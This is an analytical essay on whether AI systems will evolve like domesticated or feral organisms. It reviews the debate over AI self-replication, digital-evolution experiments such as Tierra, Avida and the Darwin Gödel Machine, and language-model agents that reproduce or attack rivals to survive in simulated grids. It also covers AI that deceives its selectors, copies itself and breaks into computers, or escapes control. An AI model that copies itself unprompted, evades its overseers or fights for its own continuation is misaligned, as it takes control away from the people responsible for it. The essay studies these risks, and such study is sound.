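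Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal one to show that natural selection applies to AI, then predicts selfishness from what blind selection has done in the wild. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. It has also produced pit bulls, since the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich stress that even an AI weapon would count as domesticated if its designers controlled its reproduction.

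They also discuss a clever AI that works out what its selectors want and hides its selfishness. They object that this explanation is close to circular, since an AI would need to be somewhat selfish already to have a reason to hide it. This objection seems hasty, because selection always starts from variants that already exist, and a rare selfish system would be enough. Their stronger objection is that, for deception to evolve, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

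Something like that has happened in agriculture. Barnyard grass is a weed of rice fields, and farmers who weed by hand pull up whatever doesn't look like rice. In some places the grass has come to resemble young rice so closely that it is hard to pick out. The farmers had foresight and a clear goal, but by removing every weed they could recognize, they made the weed harder to recognize. This isn't domestication, because farmers don't control the weed's breeding, but it suggests that foresight protects selectors only as far as they can tell what they want from what they don't.

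Boudry and Friederich point out that markets do not always reward danger. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers avoid unsafe carriers and regulators punish them. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the settlements that followed the Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor, so its failures are harder to list in advance, and that engineers understand less about how it works. They answer the last point with the example of breeding, which people did for thousands of years without understanding genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous, but breeders could still select for the traits they wanted.

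They also do not expect AI to evolve blindly if people lose control of its reproduction. A system intelligent enough to design its successors would presumably choose their traits on purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from the same possibility, in which the traits of future systems depend partly on how well earlier ones design and spread their descendants. This should not reassure humans much, however, because a mind that plans its own copying is an example of mind-driven copying, and it can still want a great many copies.

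### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two kinds of AI evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and nobody sets the criteria. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, recognised this as much the same distinction he and Friederich had drawn between domestic and feral. Both sides place Tierra, a population of self-copying programs, in the ecosystem scenario, but Boudry thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, is further from that scenario than the paper suggests.

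The paper's main objection to comparing AI with farm animals is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people have more of that ability. Breeders have selected for traits such as fur colour, milk and the size of corn cobs, which don't affect whether people stay in control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable, while selection for intelligence should make AI less controllable.

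The history of breeding supports the contrast, but not quite for the reason given. Breeders did select for control when they got rid of aggressive dogs, and turkeys became more dependent on people as a side effect of being bred for breast meat. Shepherds have also bred collies to learn quickly, and collies remain easy to keep. But no breeder has ever produced an animal that could manage the farm better than the farmer, so the history of domestication offers no evidence about the case that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

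Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess computers show that ability in one field can grow without any such desire. They are weaker evidence about a digital lawyer or programmer, whose work consists of persuading people and operating computers, the skills an escape would require. A desire for copies could also spread under ordinary owners if it made minds work harder.

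Intelligence may not be necessary. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a mindless virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals. Any attempt to control reproduction also selects for whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Resistant bacteria are a better comparison for AI that has already escaped than for AI in a data centre, where an owner, unlike a doctor treating an infection, can delete a whole lineage and start again from an old copy.

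### Many breeders

In the same paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have published it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. To the critics, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that scattered breeders are the historical norm. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences, often without any plan, produced the crops and dogs of the Middle Ages. He adds that breeders with different aims make it less likely that every lineage will converge on one type, such as the selfish and domineering one.

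| Who decides which members reproduce | Biological example | Müller, Steels and Szathmáry | Boudry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Commercial turkeys | Breeder scenario | Domesticated |
| Many people with different aims | Medieval dogs and crops | Closer to ecology | Domesticated |
| No person | Feral pigs | Ecosystem scenario | Feral |

Boudry seems right about the name, but his argument about variety works only where breeders want different things. Dog owners did, and dogs now range from lapdogs to mastiffs. Egg producers all wanted eggs, so laying hens lost their broodiness without any coordination among farms. Buyers of AI will differ over its manners and specialities, but most will want it to be cheap and capable, so any trait that accompanies cheapness or capability will spread across their systems at the same time.

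Variety also does little to prevent escapes, because a single escape may be enough. Suppose a thousand groups independently modify an AI system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing a version that copies itself unsupervised. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 63 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a single group.

The critics also argue that the scattered selectors act in stages. A developer may select for docility, but a platform then favours whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal favours whatever gets past filters, so selfish traits could return. Boudry answers that these are still human purposes. Tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as they could, and the harm came from their pursuit of profit. He sees no more reason to call an engaging chatbot selfish than to say that poodles' genes manipulate people by making poodles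 fluffy. The April paper had raised the question of who was really controlling whom when people grow sugar beet and cannabis.

Tobacco supports Boudry on who drives the numbers. Farmers grow it because smokers pay for it, and if smokers quit, farmers would plant other crops. The plant owes its success to a weakness in its users, but it still depends on demand as much as the horse did. Owners could similarly make millions of copies of a mind that flatters lonely people, even if the mind had no wish to be copied. This would be bad for those people, but the number of copies would still depend on what they paid for.

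### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral", in which he called the warning about an approaching Darwinian regime overstated. In their answer of 2 July, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that even breeding under human control can fail, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also think that useful systems will tend to be harder to control, and that an AI that can deceive people gains leverage over them, possibly including the means to reproduce.

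Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders had always judged by outward appearance, because until recently they had no access to genes. That is true, but their mistakes spread slowly. If a digital lawyer completes 3,000 trials without a serious fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a dog breeder, that rate might mean one vicious puppy in a thousand. A firm running a million copies, each handling one case a day, could have up to a thousand serious faults a day. Identical copies also share their weaknesses. Banana exporters once relied on a single variety, Gros Michel, and had to abandon it after a fungal disease spread through the plantations.

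The disagreement over deception is deeper. For Boudry, deception in the biological sense requires somebody or something that benefits from it. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes understands nothing, but its genes become more common when the trick works. He argues that a language model gets no such benefit from misleading a user, because its future copies don't depend on whether the lie succeeds. It is continuing a story in the style of the human texts it learned from. Developers also train against deceptive behaviour when they notice it, so deception probably harms the model's prospects.

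This argument holds only if its factual premise is true. Lies that please customers, or that make poor work look finished, could well affect which systems owners keep and copy. In that case, the owners themselves would be supplying the feedback Boudry asks for. How often this happens is an empirical question, and neither side offers figures.

Müller and colleagues argue for urgency by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which they broke into other computers to make the copies. They agree that this isn't yet evolution. Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral sooner or later, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI hunting feral AI. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he acknowledges that early humans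 drove many large animals to extinction. That exception matters if feral AI is more intelligent than people, but Boudry points out that it would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people.

Feral AI might also remain partly tame. A reader of Boudry's earlier essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people made. Wolves have no such ancestors, and no AI is wild in the way a wolf is. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the first generations after an escape. Over many more generations, whether AI stays tame depends on whether friendliness to humans helps or hinders a mind that runs on hardware it has taken from them.

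In another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) proposed ways to tell when breeding has given way to an ecosystem. They would check whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether those instances keep its instructions or memories, and whether it can vary them. They would also check what rewards or pressures determine which versions last, and what access the system has to the outside world, such as through cloud computers or robots. An ordinary chatbot service might meet several of these conditions while its owner remains in full control. The history of horses suggests also checking whether the population would shrink if people stopped paying for it.

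### Usefulness in place of survival

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen sides with Boudry, and argues from where values come from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die. Evolution has given animals tastes and feelings that stand in for natural selection by steering them away from harm before it kills them. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, can avoid being poisoned. Animals also inherit the desire for food, safety and offspring, and social animals inherit the desire to dominate.

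An AI system depends on data centre staff to keep the power on, and Heylighen expects that it would stop running if they didn't. Its goals come from its users, who also supply the selection pressure because they keep technologies that are useful to them. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and sees the danger in flattery that reinforces people's delusions or despair.

If this is right, AI starts from a better position than any farm animal did. Every farm animal's wild ancestors had a drive to reproduce, and after thousands of years breeders have only partly removed it. AI has no wild ancestor, but it has learned from text by people who want children and fear death, and Heylighen agrees that it absorbs human values from that text.

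But a mind can multiply without an inborn drive to do so. A user can tell an AI system to make as many copies of itself as possible, and the copying then proceeds as it would if the system had wanted it. Computer viruses also replicate without wanting to. Heylighen's account gives a reason to think an owned mind is less likely to start copying itself unprompted, but it is less informative about what would happen if somebody else started the copying.

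Selection for usefulness also depends on owners measuring the right thing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty AI agents that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their standing instructions. Altered copies of the most profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in 25 rounds. When it charged for the amount of text an agent produced and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, and successful instructions included "Silence is mandatory". The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

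Boudry could fairly say that people set the rules in both markets. His critics could reply that a sensible owner would not have wanted arithmetic agents that get nine answers in ten wrong. Egg farmers lost their broody hens in much the same way, but they had no reason to object. The experiment left out customers who check their answers and take their business elsewhere. Most real owners would notice such a collapse in accuracy, but they might not notice a slower change in something harder to check.

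*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) asks in general terms whether dependence on people makes AI beneficial to them. In its model, AI lineages need human help to reproduce, and people respond to how the lineages behave. Selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture produces faster long-run growth than either kind alone. If targeting falls below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even if the lineages cannot recover from losses by themselves.

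A simpler example with illustrative figures shows why accuracy matters. Being helpful reduces a mind's copies by 0.1 per round, and owners make 0.3 extra copies of each mind they judge helpful. If owners judge correctly two times in three, helpful minds gain 0.2 copies on average and lose 0.1, while unhelpful minds gain 0.1 and lose none, so neither group grows faster. Helpfulness spreads only if owners are right more often than that. If unhelpful minds can also make 0.1 copies per round on hardware they find themselves, owners have to be right more than 83 percent of the time. If they can make 0.2, helpful minds have no advantage even when owners judge perfectly.

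## Computer experiments with self-copying and selected programs

Since about 1990, researchers have run populations of programs that multiply, compete and change. The experiments differ in who makes the copies, who decides which programs multiply, and who hands out the computing power.

### Tierra

In Tierra, an example of the ecosystem scenario, programs copy themselves and no person chooses which ones spread. The biologist Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray placed in it a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The program finds the markers at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves a block of memory that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own simulated processor and does the same.

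The system gives each program in turn a small slice of processor time. Once the memory is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that have made the most errors. The system also flips bits at random, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so offspring sometimes differ from their parents. After 400,000 instructions, about 375 programs filled the available memory, and from then on a new program could only take the place of another.

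If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. The shortest self-copier in Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995) had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles per copy, while the original program needed 839. If nothing died, one 22-instruction program could become 32 programs before the original finished its first copy.

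Programs could also become shorter by losing their copying instructions. In Tierra a program cannot overwrite its neighbours, but it can run their code. One mutation made a marker in the middle of the original program look like the marker at its end. The mutant's offspring had only 45 instructions and no copying routine, so they reproduced by running a neighbour's. These parasites did their hosts no direct harm, but they multiplied faster and crowded them out. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not reach a copying routine and died off, and the hosts recovered. Some later programs resisted the parasites. Others, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves.

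Each program began with full control of its own copying, but some lost that control to neighbouring programs. Self-owning digital minds would face a similar problem if others could take over their hardware, which supports Hanson's case for property rights among ems.

Tierra shows what spreads when copying success, the w in the Price equation, is unrelated to usefulness to anyone else. It cannot show whether a desire to replicate would spread, because none of its programs wanted anything. Ray argues that in any computer model of evolution, whatever carries out the copying determines what counts as success. Ray also quotes Cariani, who studied emergence in robots and warned that systems like this would not serve human purposes because their criteria might diverge from ours.

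Ray's rule about copying is a little too strong, because he reversed the direction of selection while the programs still did all the copying. He did this by changing how he divided the processor time. Equal slices favoured short programs. When he gave longer programs more time per instruction, programs usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested self-copying in very small language models. Each model outputs a program that trains a new model to repeat that same program. A sandbox runs the program, and the model's occasional errors in repeating it act as mutations. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations. In each, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones could reproduce. After Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer never executes, a harmless change appeared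 in them and passed to later generations.

Selection improved these models but lowered their mutation rates. A language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, and a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving. An AI system that multiplies by copying its own file could therefore fill every computer it reached without its desires changing.

### Paying programs to calculate

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but the experimenter also chooses calculations to reward, such as adding two numbers. A program that gets the right answer receives extra processor time and therefore copies itself sooner.

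*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a typical run, which begins with one program of 100 instructions on a grid with room for 3,600 programs. About 15 of the instructions do the copying, and the rest do nothing, which leaves space for new abilities to evolve. Each new program replaces whatever was in one of the eight squares around its parent, so the fastest copiers take over. A run lasts about 10,000 generations.

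Suppose a program needs 1,000 cycles to copy itself, and extra code for a calculation raises this to 1,100. If a correct answer doubles the program's speed, the program makes 1.82 copies in the time a program without the extra code makes one. Without the reward, it makes only 0.91, and the calculation disappears from the population. The programs copy themselves, but the experimenter largely decides what they can do by choosing which calculations to reward.

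This resembles a lawyer who owns herself and pays for copies out of her fees. She decides whether to copy herself, but can afford only what her clients' payments cover. In the version of Avida used in *An interplay of resource availability, population size and mutation rate*, a program that completes a calculation uses up part of an external resource. If that resource is scarce, the reward can run short when many programs do the same calculation, somewhat as the lawyers' wage falls when there are more of them.

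An Avida program that can't copy itself leaves no descendants, however well it does the calculations it is rewarded for. The same is true of self-owning minds that earn wages, but not of hens that no longer brood, because incubators can hatch their eggs.

Programs do not always evolve the traits that experimenters meant to reward. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls that a bug in the team's software sometimes made an early version evolve in strange directions overnight.

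### Choosing parents by test score

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents write their own successors, but people wrote the rule for choosing which agents do so. The system started with one coding agent, made of a language model and some surrounding software, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the records of its own test performance, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its software. The new agent then takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent. Otherwise, the system discards it.

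An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score but falls with the number of children it already has. Suppose one agent scores 40 percent and has four children, while another scores 20 percent and has one. Dividing score by children gives 10 and 20, so the second agent is about twice as likely to be the next parent. The researchers wanted to explore many designs, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later. An owner with the same aim might limit copies of the best digital lawyer, even when each extra copy would earn more than it cost.

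After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system did worse when the original agent made all the modifications, or when each new agent could build only on the latest version.

This copying is almost entirely owner-driven. The agents produce their own successors, but wanting more of them would help an agent only if it led to a higher score. The experiment could not have bred a new desire into the language model itself, because only the tools and working methods around the model changed. The agents also had no power to change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

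Later systems have changed parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well whole lineages perform. An owner who used this approach with digital lawyers might copy a mediocre lawyer whose successors turned out well. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds shared experience, so one lineage can use discoveries made in another.

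Another successor, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This gives agents more control over what their descendants are like, but not necessarily over how many they have, as long as people still choose the parents. If agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, a high score would no longer be the only way to get descendants.

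### Language models that can choose to reproduce

The programs in Tierra could not choose whether to copy themselves, but researchers can give a language model that choice. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed AI agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce an offspring. It gains 50 units from each piece of food and dies if it runs out of energy. Its instructions contain these rules and a list of possible actions, but no goal.

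The study used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but tested reproduction in isolation only with GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Food was plentiful, and agents could not attack or share. Over 200 steps, the population grew exponentially and few agents died. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching 150 units, but a substantial minority saved more first. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the agents had "intrinsic reproductive drives".

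The evidence for such a drive is weak. At every step an agent had to choose one of six actions, including "reproduce". An agent that chose at random would reproduce, on average, on the sixth step after it became able to. With enough food within reach, random choice would also produce exponential growth, with most births near the 150-unit threshold. The study compares the agents' movements with a random walk, but it doesn't compare their reproduction with random choice. It also doesn't report how often agents reproduced when they could.

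The agents' words may reveal little, as a sample response from a later experiment with room for 60 agents shows. One agent had 343 units, enough for two offspring. It mentioned future reproduction among its plans, then stayed where it was. In the same experiment, GPT-4.1-mini often tried to reproduce and seldom shared food, while GPT-4o shared a lot and occasionally attacked. Any inclination these models have differs even between models from the same company.

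The study's figures for survival are clearer. In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent after the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way, and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy. The percentages correspond to six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked five times without the added sentence and once with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 8 percent of the time.

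Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's milder behaviour in the "game" points to a real survival instinct in the original version. This is somewhat plausible, since a person might fight for her life but play a game gently. But both versions used the same grid and rules. If one sentence can nearly remove the tendency, it looks more like a response to the wording. Some models also followed instructions at the expense of survival. When told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone, GPT-4o complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

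The researchers attribute the survival behaviour to human-written text, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, and leave open whether the models have goals or are matching patterns. Imitation seems the safer explanation for reproduction, because people have written a great deal about living things that eat, grow and have young, and the instructions describe such a world. The evidence for a preference would be stronger if an agent kept reproducing under differently worded instructions, did so more often than chance, and gave up something else it had consistently chosen in order to reproduce. A population can grow through imitation alone, but that growth may be easier to stop.

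*TerraLingua* (2026) shows how much the instructions can matter, though it is not a replication study. It puts 20 agents running the same language model on a grid where they can gather food, write messages for others to find, and use energy to produce offspring. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so a population can last only if its members reproduce. The researchers ran each version five times, for at most 3,000 steps per run.

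| What changed | Average survival of the population |
|---|---|
| Main version: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 steps |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 steps |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 steps |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 steps |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 steps |

When the agents were given only the physical rules, populations lasted at least fifteen lifetimes. When the instructions also encouraged creativity, without discouraging reproduction, the agents wrote a great deal, neglected food and almost never reproduced, so the population died out after little more than one lifetime. An AI analysis of the logs found 0.018 cases of reproduction per agent, or about one for every 55 agents.

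Plentiful food didn't reliably lead to growth either, though the longer memory in that version may have been part of the reason. An agent in the main version announced, "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." A person might write the same thing, and the creative agents ran on the same model, so the statement may not reflect the desire for offspring that it suggests.

Other simulations make reproduction more like human parenthood. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), newborns start with so little health that they usually need food from a parent. In one version of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), reproduction requires one agent to propose and another to accept, and both use up resources. The agents there get no examples or advice on how to behave, so their choices reflect what the model learned in training. Such experiments may reveal more about how people write about families than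 about what an AI system would do with a chance to copy itself.

### Ability and inclination

In these grid worlds, an agent reproduces by naming an action, and the simulator creates the offspring. The choice may therefore be evidence of the agent's inclination, but not of its ability to copy itself outside the simulation. Other tests measure that ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that some AI agents can start new copies of themselves when a task calls for it, and Hintze found that several leading models can write programs that reproduce.

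An AI system can be able to copy itself without being inclined to. For example, a system that manages a company's servers may know exactly how to start another copy of itself but never do so without an instruction. An agent that keeps choosing "reproduce" in a grid simulation has the inclination, but it could not rent a computer to run a copy. To copy itself unprompted, a system needs both the ability and the inclination, along with some way to pay for the hardware or take it. If an owner or user orders the copies, the system needs only the ability.

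Selection can affect an agent's ability to make successors separately from its inclination to make them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps only agents that can still edit code, which preserves an ability they need to make successors, but it does not reward them for making successors unasked.

### Who pays for the experiment

Masumori and Ikegami limited their reproduction test to GPT-4o-mini because unlimited growth made running the models prohibitively expensive. In the later experiment, they allowed no more than 60 agents. The agents chose when to reproduce, and each offspring required 150 units of energy, which agents could pick up from the ground. But the researchers, who owned the agents and paid to run them, limited the population to what they could afford.

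| Experiment | Who makes the copy | What decides when it happens | How researchers limit resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The program | The program's own code | Fixed memory and a rule for sharing processor time |
| Avida | The program | The program's own code | A fixed grid, with extra processor time for chosen calculations |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent agent | A rule based on scores and number of children | One new agent per round, for 80 rounds |
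| Sugarscape-style grid | The simulator | The agent's choice, if it has enough energy | Cheap models or a limit of 60 agents |

Researchers who let programs copy themselves can still control the population through its resources, but only as long as the programs cannot escape. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on real machines might become viruses that would be hard to remove.

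A market would differ from Tierra and Avida in ways that affect both growth and selection. Tierra's memory has a fixed size, whereas investors build more data centres when copies earn enough to pay for them. In Avida one experimenter decides which calculations to reward, while real buyers disagree, change their minds and switch to cheaper suppliers. Tierra also has no owners competing for customers, so it cannot show whether owners would hold back copies to keep prices up.

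These worlds also leave out a self-owning mind's most important choice, which is how much of its income to spend on copies. Eager minds took over in the earlier example because they spent more of theirs that way. To estimate how much real minds would spend, an experiment would have to let agents earn money and spend it on copies or on other things they might value. Agents on a grid can save energy, share it or have offspring, but these options are a poor substitute for everything a wealthy digital mind might buy.

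A more realistic test would put agents in the real economy. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) proposes doing this with agents that have to maintain themselves, and notes that AI agents can increasingly use payment systems and online services. Such agents would face real prices and deal with people outside the experimenter's control. Researchers would learn more about markets, but they could not rerun the economy under different rules, as Ray could with Tierra. They would also have to keep control of the agents. Masumori is cautious about releasing the full code for live agents that can modify themselves, because others could misuse it.

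## How AI systems in use today are copied

Companies already run AI systems in very large numbers for paying customers. A present-day AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets during training. Loading the file onto chips and giving it a conversation or a task starts an instance. Every instance begins with the same weights and differs only in what it has read and written since it started. When the session ends, that material is lost unless somebody has saved the text. One loaded copy usually handles many sessions at once, so ten thousand instances don't need ten thousand copies of the file.

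Starting an instance is most like copying the digital lawyer, but a model can also multiply in looser ways. Its developer can publish the weights or train a successor. Somebody else can collect the model's answers and train a different model to give similar ones, which is called distillation.

| How the model multiplies | Who decides | Who pays | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting another instance | Customers, within limits the developer sets | Customers, or the developer and its investors | All the weights, plus any saved text |
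| Releasing the weights | The developer once, then anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | All the weights, which the new holder can alter |
| Training a successor | The developer | The developer and its investors | Data and methods, and sometimes the old weights as a starting point |
| Training another model on its outputs | Whoever collects the outputs | The same party | Whatever the outputs reveal, and possibly more |

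Agents do often start further agents to divide up a job, but they do it on a customer's task and with a customer's money.

The table's last entry is "possibly more" because of an experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a model prefer owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. If a model had a desire for copies of itself, that desire might therefore pass unnoticed to a model with the same starting weights, but probably not to a rival company's model by this route.

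### How many instances there are

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate combines two methods, both based on OpenAI's daily output, which Epoch AI put at about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments). The first divides that output by the roughly 240,000 tokens a person gets through when thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. The second divides it by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed to do a day's worth of human programming tasks, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

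The estimate's range is so wide mostly because it is hard to say what counts as one AI worker. The estimate also covers only the tasks that models could do in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* later estimated that memory chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agent sessions at once. Because agents can work around the clock, Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that they could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents if they all used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

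These figures measure capacity, and the hardware will run that many agents only if there is demand for them. Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. At current prices, that fifth would bring in 2.6 to 5.3 trillion dollars a year. If developers' revenues keep growing fivefold annually, they will reach only about 1 trillion dollars by the end of 2027, enough to pay for about a fifth to two-fifths of the agents offered to customers. Prices would then have to fall, or machines would stand idle.

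So far there is little sign of a glut. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, and expected the best models to become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Yet Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period, and the rest of the growth came from using that power better.

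### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

An OpenAI project from 2026 shows owner-driven copying within a single job. In September, the company set an unreleased model to work on several famous mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 100 agents settled a question about idealised fluids without friction in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that the harder Navier–Stokes problem, about real fluids, was within reach. It moved agents over from other problems until the successful group numbered about 10,000, and that group had a solution 88 hours after the first agents started.

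That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as 440 people work in a year. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost 6.5 million dollars, or a little over 7 dollars per agent-hour. OpenAI's executives gave the cost only as "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

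In Anthropic's smaller project, about 950 instances of its model Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the gene-editing tool (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). That comes to about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Other scientists dispute how much credit each company deserves, but not that the companies ordered the copying.

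Owners can evidently want copies for reputation or research as well as for sale. Neither job fits the simplest case, in which an owner copies a mind because a buyer will pay more than it costs. The prize for Navier–Stokes is one million dollars, probably less than the run cost, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. The company said it wanted to evaluate the model and tell the world how fast AI was progressing. When owners have such motives, the number of copies depends more on their ambitions and budget than on the going wage.

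Partway through, OpenAI finished a further-trained version of the model and switched its agents to it. The agents kept working on the same problem, with the group's earlier notes and results but different weights. If the older version had wanted to continue, the switch would have ended its part in the work without anyone having to consider that.

### What cheaper copies do to the number

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions at a set level of accuracy fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

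How many more copies this makes worthwhile depends on how quickly buyers run out of uses for them. In the earlier example, law firms paid 100 − N/10 a day for each of N digital lawyers, and competing owners stopped at 800 copies because each cost 20 to run. If the running cost falls 13-fold, to about 1.54, they stop at 985. The firms have almost run out of contracts, so the fall in cost adds less than a quarter to the population. If buyers instead wanted twice as much work whenever its price halved, the same fall would raise the number from 800 to 10,400. If they wanted four times as much, it would rise to about 135,000.

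Spending suggests that the market for AI work is far from saturated. Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly 10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If demand were like the law firms', cheaper copies would have reduced the bill. However, part of the money goes to training, and part to models that cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running the newest models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year even as any fixed level of ability got cheaper. Many customers have used their savings to buy a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one.

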